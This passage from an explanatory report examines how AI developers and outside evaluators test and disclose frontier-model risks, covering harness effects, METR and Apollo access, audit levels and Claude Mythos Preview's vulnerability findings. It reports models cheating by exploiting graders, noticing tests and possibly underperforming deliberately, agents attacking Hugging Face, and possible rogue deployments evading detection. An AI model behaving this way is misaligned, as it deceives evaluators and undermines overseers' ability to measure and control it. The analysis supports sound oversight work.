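Google had also promised to explain what part outsiders, including governments, played in assessing its models. It did not answer direct questions about whether British or American government evaluators had received Gemini 2.5 Pro (Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card in apparent violation* (2025)). *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, records that the first model card, dated 16 April, didn't mention outside testers, and that Google added a reference to unnamed "third party external testers" twelve days later. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter calling the delay a breach of trust.

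Unlike with xAI, few people doubted that Google had tested its model. This made Google's silence more suspicious, but only for a short time, and the company could say that the model was still a preview. That explanation would be more convincing if Google had also waited for the final version before publishing the benchmark results.

California has since limited this kind of delay. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and, by the time it releases a new frontier model, a transparency report summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), updated two days before the law took effect, states that it complies. The report only has to summarize the assessments, so a developer can still leave out individual tests.

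xAI's own reporting has also improved. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November of that year, the company described tests of both versions of the model, one that reasons before it answers and one that responds directly. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August, the day the model came out. Five days later xAI added a public list of changes, including corrected results on four tests, among them one of hacking ability and one on self-harm. Errors in a first edition are a reason for caution about scores published on launch day. But readers can now see what xAI corrected, whereas in July 2025 they had nothing to compare.

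### How a harness, a budget and a marking rule change a score

On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the information a model keeps available while it works. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models. OpenAI told customers that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, which is true only of the higher score.

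Both scores are accurate, but they measure different things. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends a shared setup for comparing models and the strongest realistic setup for finding out what a model can do. By that standard, the 62.7% belongs in a comparison with rival models and the 99.9% in an estimate of Astra's abilities. Comparing the 99.9% with a competitor's score on the Standard harness would credit Astra with work done partly by the software around it.

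For dangerous capabilities, the higher figure is usually more relevant, because an attacker can also choose the harness. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its simulated computer networks when the harness used compaction, which condenses earlier steps so that the model keeps important information during a long task. A test without compaction would have understated how capable, and therefore how dangerous, the model was.

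The limit on how many tokens a model may use in a test has a similar effect. According to OpenAI, when the UK AI Security Institute raised the limit in its simulated cyberattacks from 10 million tokens to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59%. It was still improving at the highest limit, so that result is a lower bound on what the models could do. At GPT-6.2 Astra's list prices, 100 million tokens would cost between $800 and $4,000, depending on the mix of input and output, an amount a criminal group could easily afford.

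A low success rate can mislead in the same way if attackers can try again. If each attempt costs $100 and succeeds 5% of the time, a success costs $2,000 on average, which may be far less than the attacker stands to gain. ISED similarly distinguishes a test with a single trial from one in which users ask the same question in hundreds of ways. If a safeguard fails against 2% of independent attempts, someone who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of getting through at least once.

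The marking rule can affect a result even more than the budget does. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and a model's time horizon is the length at which METR estimates it succeeds half the time. Some models cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in the program that marks their work, and METR has to decide how to count those runs. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when METR stopped counting successes obtained by cheating.

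The way cheating was counted made a far larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reported in June 2026 that the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if it counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although the model and its answers were the same.

Counting every cheat as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting them all as failures may be too harsh, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to finish the task honestly. Leaving those runs out assumes that the tasks on which the model cheated were no harder than the rest. The lowest figure is the safest guide to what a customer can rely on. METR says that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the other two figures mainly show that the result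 depends on how cheating is scored. If a developer quoted any of the three without explaining the scoring, readers couldn't interpret the number, even though it was accurate.

### Comparing the risk section with the sales table

Readers can compare a developer's announcement with its system card to check whether it tried as hard to bring out the model's abilities in the risk tests as in the benchmarks it advertises. A high benchmark score attracts customers, while a low score on a dangerous capability may keep the model under a threshold that would require costly safeguards. The developer therefore has a reason to try harder on the benchmarks. Its staff may do so without intending to deceive anyone, because more people work on the product.

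| Condition | A difference that should lower confidence in a reassuring risk result |
|---|---|
| Model | The announcement covers the final model at its highest effort setting; the risk test used an earlier or weaker version |
| Harness | The model had tools, memory and retries in the sales tests but only a plain chat window in the risk test |
| Budget | The risk test stopped at a low token limit while scores were still rising |
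| Attempts | The announcement gives the best of several runs; the risk section gives the average or a single run |
| Refusals | The risk test counted a refusal as inability, or left the safeguards on |

OpenAI's playbook supports the same standard. It calls avoidable under-elicitation (failing to bring out what a model can do) "a measurement failure". It recommends that capability evaluators at least run OpenAI's models through Codex, its coding agent, because ordinary users are likely to do so. A risk test that gives a model less help than a paying customer gets would not meet that standard.

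A reader could apply the check to GPT-6 Astra by asking whether its biology and cyber tests used the same context management that raised its score on the puzzles from 62.7% to 99.9%. If they did, a low score would be fairly good evidence of a real limit. If the card doesn't include this information, the score is best treated as a minimum. The check matters most where a developer says a model falls short of a threshold. Stronger elicitation could raise GPT-6.2 Astra's High ratings in biology and self-improvement, but not its Critical rating in cybersecurity.

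Some differences have innocent explanations. A harness built for programming may be useless for questions about viruses, and a risk test repeated on every new model may keep an old setup so that scores remain comparable. In either case, the developer can explain the choice and add one run under stronger conditions. A mismatch in the other direction, with more effort in the risk section, is not a safety concern, though customers may see less impressive results than the card describes.

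### The STREAM standard

A reader can make this comparison only if the system card describes the conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what a system card should contain. It draws on consultation with 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, and its first version covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat that a test addresses, how the testers built and marked the test, how they elicited the model's abilities, the model's results, a comparison such as human performance, and the interpretation of the results.

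Under STREAM's elicitation criteria, for example, a developer should state exactly which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were active and what it did to get the model's best performance. Under the interpretation criteria, it should say what result would have changed its conclusion. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and include that body's statement in the model card. STREAM measures how well a developer reports a test, so a poor test can score highly if the developer describes it fully.

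*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because they were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Two of the three researchers had also led work on the standard. For each company's best-reported test, OpenAI's card at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's 5 of 19.

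Collectively, the cards at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison, and fully met 8 of those, so each company could have improved its card by copying the others. No card met any of the remaining seven. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of the evidence that would have led the company to a different conclusion. So even with the best cards of that season, outsiders could not properly compare the effort behind the risk results with the effort behind the figures used to sell the models.

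Leaving out a harder version of a test can make a new model look no more capable than its predecessor. OpenAI reported the same score, 59%, for o3 and the older o1 on a virology test by the non-profit SecureBio. It had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio later tested both models on the harder version it recommends, in which they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The version OpenAI used may have been too easy to separate them. OpenAI did say which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 system card came out, so this is poor evidence of concealment. But a reader who relied on the two 59% scores would have missed a real improvement in an ability that matters for biological risk.

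Google DeepMind's model card compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and roughly the same on the other three. One of the human scores came from a harder version of the test, so that comparison favors the model. Even so, the comparison with experts is more worrying than a chart showing a new model slightly outperforming an old one.

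These counts cover only three cards, all of which predate the standard, and the researchers accept that others might score some criteria differently. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment before publishing. They had the impression that cards had become more detailed over time, and the longer cards of 2026 may well score better.

STREAM also has no checklist item for listing every test the developer ran. Its criteria apply only to the tests that appear in a card, so a developer could meet all of them for ten published tests and omit an eleventh that went badly.

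## What outside evaluators with private access can vouch for

An outside evaluator with access to a developer's records might find a test missing from the system card, and can run its own tests on a model that the public can't use. But its report adds little to the developer's account if the evaluator had only a few days, saw only what the developer chose to show it, and needed permission to publish.

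### What an evaluator needs

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish false negatives, where an evaluator misses a model's dangerous ability, from false positives, where it overestimates one. Most evaluators get only "black-box" access, usually for days rather than weeks. They can send the model requests and read its replies but cannot look inside it.

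A new model often needs new tests, and old tests break in ways that take time to notice. An evaluator in a hurry runs fewer trials and misses rare behaviour. If a model sabotages its work in 5% of runs, an evaluator who does 10 runs has a 60% chance of never seeing it. With 60 runs, the chance falls to about 5%. Haste can also cause false positives, because the evaluator may not discover that a model got an alarming score by exploiting a flaw in the test.

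Evaluators need a helpful-only version of the model, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, with its filters switched off. Otherwise they may mistake refusals for inability, and a reassuring result may not hold once somebody gets past the safeguards. They also need the finished product to test those safeguards.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. These reasoning traces can show that a model recognised it was being tested and deliberately did badly, or that it tried hard and failed. An evaluator who sees only the answers can't tell which happened, and may report a false negative. The traces are a good guide only if the developer hasn't trained the model to make its reasoning look harmless, and the evaluator has to learn that from the developer.

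Internal documents can help an evaluator avoid a different mistake, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error: being right about the model it tested but wrong about the company. A company may have a well-controlled public product but also an internal model with wider permissions that no outsider has examined. It may loosen a filter or add a tool after the test. Thieves who copied the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could run it without the safeguards the evaluator had approved. Incident reports and records of computing use can alert an evaluator to such problems.

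An evaluator also needs to choose its own tests. If the developer chooses them, the evaluator can confirm the developer's figures but will rarely find a danger that the developer overlooked or preferred not to examine.

If the evaluator can't publish freely, its readers are likely to be the ones who make the error, because they may assume that the reports the developer approved are a fair sample of all the evaluator's reports.

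Developers have reasons to limit access. An evaluator can sometimes work out details of a model's design from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. Evaluators who study a safeguard learn how to defeat it, and those who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts and reading rooms on company premises.

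### How long evaluators get

The European Union's Code of Practice calls at least 20 working days of testing appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, says that at least 20 are often necessary for substantially new systems. Few documented tests have lasted that long. The table's dates and durations come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which was compiled with the help of an AI model and then spot-checked.

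| Model and launch | Evaluator | Documented testing time | Approximate working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Access 7 days before launch | 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 6 |
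| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 |

GPT-5 comes closest to the standard. METR received its first version of the model on 10 July 2025, 20 working days before the launch, but it is unclear whether METR still had access by then. OpenAI gave outside testers more time with GPT-4o in 2024, when they had early versions for about two and a half months before release. The table may not be typical of the industry, because it can include only companies that disclosed how long evaluators had access. When a company discloses that evaluators had little time, readers can at least give the results less weight.

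A short test may be enough for a minor update, especially if the evaluator has automated tests ready. Both standards allow for this, since they apply to "most" risks and to "substantially novel" systems. A short test is much less useful when an evaluator finds something it doesn't understand.

This happened to Apollo Research, a non-profit that looks for deception in AI models, when it tested Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo got one version on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, ten days before the launch, and has indicated that it had less testing time than those dates suggest. According to Anthropic's system card, the model often remarked in its reasoning that it was being tested, so its good behaviour was poor evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Apollo would have needed new experiments to find out, which it expected to take a long time, and it decided not to give a formal assessment.

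Apollo declined to give a verdict on the model and let Anthropic report that decision, so readers learned that the tests had not settled whether the model had a serious problem. If Apollo had written that it had found no serious problem, many readers would have taken that as approval. Its decision isn't evidence that the model was dangerous. Anthropic released the model without Apollo's verdict, so the arrangement did not require one before launch.

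### METR's work since 2023

METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude before their release in March 2023. Many people later called this work an audit, but METR rejected the word and described the tests as informal pilots or research collaborations. It had worked under an NDA, with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that its results would affect the decision to release the models.

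ARC had also lacked the access for a proper evaluation. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on a chosen task) and never received the version OpenAI released. That version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, which might have helped it in ARC's tests. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that ARC would have to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could make a reliable judgement.

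By the time METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it could read the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of that reasoning found that the model had cheated many times, and helped METR decide that it was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" of factual questions about matters METR couldn't observe, which made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading.

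METR's judgement of GPT-5 therefore depended partly on OpenAI's honesty. A false written answer would be riskier for OpenAI than a vague public statement, since employees could recognise it as false. But the public can't examine the answers closely, because METR redacted details of the checklist from its report. Lucas Sato of METR said the other redactions were some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background to an interim report METR had sent OpenAI. He said none of them had affected METR's conclusions.

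In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a version without guardrails and the raw reasoning traces. Because the model cheated, METR could not get a reliable measurement. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Its conclusion was therefore not fully independent of OpenAI.

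METR (2026) warned the public not to treat its work on this evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the report only for confidential material, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information.

METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model misbehaving, because this suggested that the monitoring would catch worse behaviour too. METR wrote that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. This argument makes sense, but it means an evaluator can't reassure anyone by testing the model alone, since good and bad behaviour can both be signs of danger. METR argued that evaluators need deep access to a company's internal systems, which a traditional test before release doesn't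 provide.

METR had tried a broader approach that spring with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and private information about how it used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to shut down.

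None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report, but each could withdraw silently at any point before it had cleared its private information for publication. If a fifth company had joined and then left after a bad finding, METR could have published the same report about the other four without lying, and readers would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

METR's *Brief independent investigation* of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face followed on 26 August. METR's *Featured Research* page lists it as a partnership, meaning METR worked with the company involved. OpenAI had run the agents, so METR needed OpenAI's records to study their actions and messages to one another. Hugging Face would have had its own traces of the break-in, which OpenAI could not edit, but these would not have shown the agents' reasoning. METR's account of why the agents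 acted is therefore harder to check than the break-in itself.

METR's president explained the incident to a Senate subcommittee five weeks later (Painter, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI has since dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on the METR report, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration. He points out that the dismissals, justified or not, may make other employees wary of talking to evaluators.

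### Reviews of redacted reports

Anthropic has also asked METR to review its risk reports, which it publishes with redactions. In the first, from 2025, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR (2025) received both the full and redacted drafts, then obtained more private evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and METR's review went through several revisions.

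METR could compare the two drafts to see what the public would miss, and it discussed the redactions in its review. It could object publicly to a redaction, but Anthropic still decided what went into its own report. METR also acknowledged that a developer determined to game the review could probably have done so.

METR (2026) had similar access when it reviewed two successive versions of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Both times, it thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, and it named places where further analysis would help. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the later version. An evaluator can vouch quite well for whether a developer has presented its evidence clearly, because it has read both the evidence and the summary.

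Outside evaluators have a harder time vouching for evidence that a company never put in its report. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report with a section on automated AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that there were no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But Anthropic relied heavily on private material that it only summarized, including internal tests and a survey of how its staff used the models. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. A company that summarizes its evidence can avoid a dispute over redactions without publishing any more of that evidence.

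METR reviewed the argument and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported it (METR, 2026). It thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and Anthropic had framed them poorly. METR's earlier research had also found that people often give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic let this criticism appear, which is good evidence that, at least then, it was not using its contract with METR to buy praise.

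METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026, on very different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

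To review the section on automated research, a METR team spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed the people who build its models. The terms were better because METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic believed they had not reached.

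The threshold is reached when AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best estimate that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. The range is so wide that METR, even with 11 weeks of unusually good access, could not establish whether Anthropic had reached the threshold.

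Readers can't repeat METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers" (quoted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). That reason is believable, since a rival would learn a great deal from Anthropic's internal test scores. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

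Readers who trust METR have learned that Anthropic's threshold was in doubt, which they could not have learned from Anthropic. METR's disagreement with the company makes its judgement more credible, because agreeing would have been easier. But the 80% is one team's estimate, and other experts who saw the same evidence might have put it higher or lower.

### Government institutes

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test unreleased models with the developers' cooperation. They don't depend on developers for funding, and they can consult security agencies about weapons and hacking. But they can still face time pressure. CAISI had one week to test Claude Opus 4.5, including at least two or three days of attempts to break the safeguards, and one week to test Opus 4.6.

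The institutes withhold more than test questions. In February 2024 AISI said it would keep the details of its methods confidential so that developers couldn't prepare for its tests, and would publish only some results, leaving out proprietary material and anything that affected national security. It also said that it was not a regulator, so an AISI test doesn't give a developer a licence to release a model. If AISI says nothing about a model, it may have found nothing or may be unable to discuss what it found.

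The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes some detailed results on named models, including its tests of Claude Mythos Preview. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* plots models' success on tasks such as hacking and simplified self-replication against the models' release dates. AISI ran these tests itself over several years, so the charts are good evidence of how fast abilities are growing, but they don't help a customer decide whether the safeguards on a particular product work.

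Governments have their own interests too. In September 2025 CAISI published a detailed and critical comparison of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI didn't need permission. Its results for unreleased American models have often reached the public through the developers' system cards. Differences in the published criticism of the two countries' models may therefore reflect different publication rules as well as differences between the models.

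### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit of a developer can justify. At higher levels, the auditor has more time and access and could detect more kinds of deception.

| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with and without filters; reasoning traces; some documents | Abilities that take skill to elicit; undisclosed models; any intentional concealment |
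| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the models' internals; safety documents; samples of training records; staff interviews | Problems in areas it didn't sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and major decisions, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with inspection of the hardware and unannounced visits | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

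They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two higher levels might cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. Most of the tests in the table of testing times fall short of AAL-1, which assumes a few weeks' work. METR's access for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol fits AAL-1. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic, which included staff interviews and access to internal records, come close to AAL-2, but a full AAL-2 audit would also cover company practices well beyond automated research.

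No published engagement reaches AAL-3, and at AAL-1 and AAL-2 the auditor assumes the company isn't actively deceiving it. Today's evaluators can therefore vouch that a developer has not been obviously careless in the areas they examined, but not that it hasn't hidden a model from them.

The 2026 proposal's contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which would be likely to carry out such audits. The people who define a good audit may therefore later sell or perform one. This possible conflict of interest doesn't make the levels wrong, and the proposal partly addresses it by calling for a separate body to supervise the auditors.

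Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, doubts that anyone is ready to audit these risks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young and that companies' claims are too imprecise for an auditor to confirm or refute. For example, developers report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. She wants more of the evidence in public so that other researchers can argue about it.

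Her objection applies less to some claims than to others. An auditor with records of computing use can check whether a company paused a training run when it said it did. But even an auditor with full access could not look up whether a model would try to escape human control next year. Evaluators can offer only informed opinions on claims like that, and readers would learn more from several evaluators who formed theirs separately.

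### Payment and continued access

An auditor that depends on a client's fees has a reason to please that client. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop enormous frauds, as warnings about auditors that depend on a few large clients. METR avoids the most obvious version of this problem. It states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for this work, although companies give it access to their models and free tokens, which it also uses for research and engineering.

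METR still depends on developers for access. It lists 15 evaluations of models or groups of models on the same page, and carried out 12 of them in partnership with developers. The three without any company involvement all covered Chinese models that anyone could download.

METR says this dependence affected the Frontier Risk Report. It offered companies the silent exit partly to keep good relations with them, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions. Few evaluators have been so open about this, and METR's account gives readers a specific reason to think the report is more likely to be too polite than too harsh.

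METR also told readers that Anthropic's February argument was inadequate and that its models might have crossed a threshold in July, and Anthropic kept working with METR. This suggests that an evaluator can disagree with a developer and keep its access, at least when the disagreement is about analysis and the overall risk still appears low. Outsiders don't know what would happen if an evaluator advised a company not to release a profitable model.

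Developers also choose their evaluators, so even if every evaluator were honest, a company could prefer those whose methods tend to find fewer problems. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors. They also want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do, if a company refuses access without a good reason. An evaluator that fears losing access would find that difficult unless its rivals did the same.

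### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September essay, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. That month, the two companies also signed the White House's voluntary accord, which calls for outside auditors. The details took longer to settle, and in October Reuters found that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

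Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees would have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of the models would stay off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question the redactions in public as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

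That last right is an improvement on OpenAI's excerpted contracts, under which the terms themselves are secret, but it is too early to judge how well the right works. Readers of METR's November report knew how much evidence they were missing, but they still didn't get it.

METR has the most generous terms of the three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, which reviews Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons, started in the lowest tier. Because "independent evaluators" can have very different rights, readers need to know which tier applies. Anthropic accepts in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally.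 METR meets the financial conditions, but its account of the Frontier Risk Report suggests that it depends on developers' cooperation.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, the day before it published the GPT-6.2 card. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

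Apollo's terms allow OpenAI to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI can't redact something merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been off for a week. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo found no other proof, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined a request for formal confirmation and that this limited Apollo's conclusions.

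Mowshowitz welcomes the four projects but argues that they don't fulfil Altman's pledge of employee-level access. The evaluators are on short pilots, can talk to only some staff and have no access to the company's Slack. Transluce can't publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. All three dismissed safety researchers also consider the terms a retreat from the pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing evaluators negotiate over small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He said he asked colleagues why the negotiations were necessary if Altman had already promised employee-level access.

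The published scope of the projects supports the former employees' criticism, although people who lost their jobs at OpenAI may judge it harshly. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than METR proposed, and a broader study of monitoring has not yet been agreed. None of the four evaluators is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. If their reports are favourable, readers will have better evidence about one large training run and several of OpenAI's tests, but will still have to take the company's word that it applied its safety rules to everything else.

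## Claude Mythos Preview: a danger claim checked from outside

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to put on general sale. Only about 50 organisations could use it. But repairs to flaws in widely used software are usually public, so outsiders have been able to check more of this warning than of most others.

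### The announcement

Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its first for a model that ordinary customers could not buy. Anthropic reported there that the model could find zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the people who maintain the software, and turn many of them into working attacks. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a programme in which launch partners including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, along with more than 40 other organisations, would use the model to find and repair flaws in their own products. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

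On the same page, Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had the highest scores of any model yet developed on a range of coding tasks. In *Section 6* of the card, it reported that the model scored 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, against 57.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The model only narrowly beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on graduate-level science questions, by 94.5% to 94.3%. R&D World's *Mythos leads 17 of 18 published comparisons* (2026) put the median lead at 13.1 points on the tests where the model came first, and noted that no independent party had verified the figures.

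Anthropic disclosed weaknesses in some of these scores. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online, the model scored 86.9%. Some answers had leaked onto the internet, so Anthropic also ran the test without search tools or time to reason. The model still got 24% right, which suggests it had memorised part of the test. On the USA Mathematical Olympiad it scored 97.6%, but the three AI judges were Gemini and two of Anthropic's own models, one of them Mythos Preview itself. This is a limited weakness because each solution received the lowest of the three marks, so a lenient Anthropic judge could not have raised a score above Gemini's.

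In its warning, Anthropic told the public that the flaws were real and severe, that the model had found them with little help, and that earlier models could not match it. Anthropic also implied that a general release would have done harm and that it was holding the model back for this reason.

### Whether the flaws are real

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that the model had found thousands of flaws of high or critical severity. They could describe very few, because maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of them and publishing the rest would have helped attackers. They acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify, and published cryptographic fingerprints of several undisclosed flaws so that outsiders could later confirm Anthropic had known of them.

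Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that Anthropic had given no false-positive rate, the share of reported flaws that turn out not to be flaws. Without that rate, outsiders could not tell how many of the "thousands" of reported flaws were real, and it was too early to find out from public records. In mid-April VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, searched the public catalogue of known flaws and found 40 entries crediting Anthropic's researchers, only one of which mentioned Glasswing.

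On 22 May, in a progress report also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that 1,587 (90.6%) of the 1,752 flaws checked so far, all rated high or critical by the model, were real. Outside security firms hired by Anthropic did the checking, except in a few cases that Anthropic checked itself. Mozilla, one of the partners that Anthropic had not hired, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of Firefox while testing the model. Mozilla had little reason to count false alarms as flaws, because its own engineers had to make the repairs.

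Anthropic's dashboard (2026) shows that by 2 November the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% of them. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew that 629 of them had been repaired. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, preserves the dashboard's figures for May, when maintainers had repaired 97 of 1,596 reported flaws. The share repaired had doubled by November, but only from 6% to 12%.

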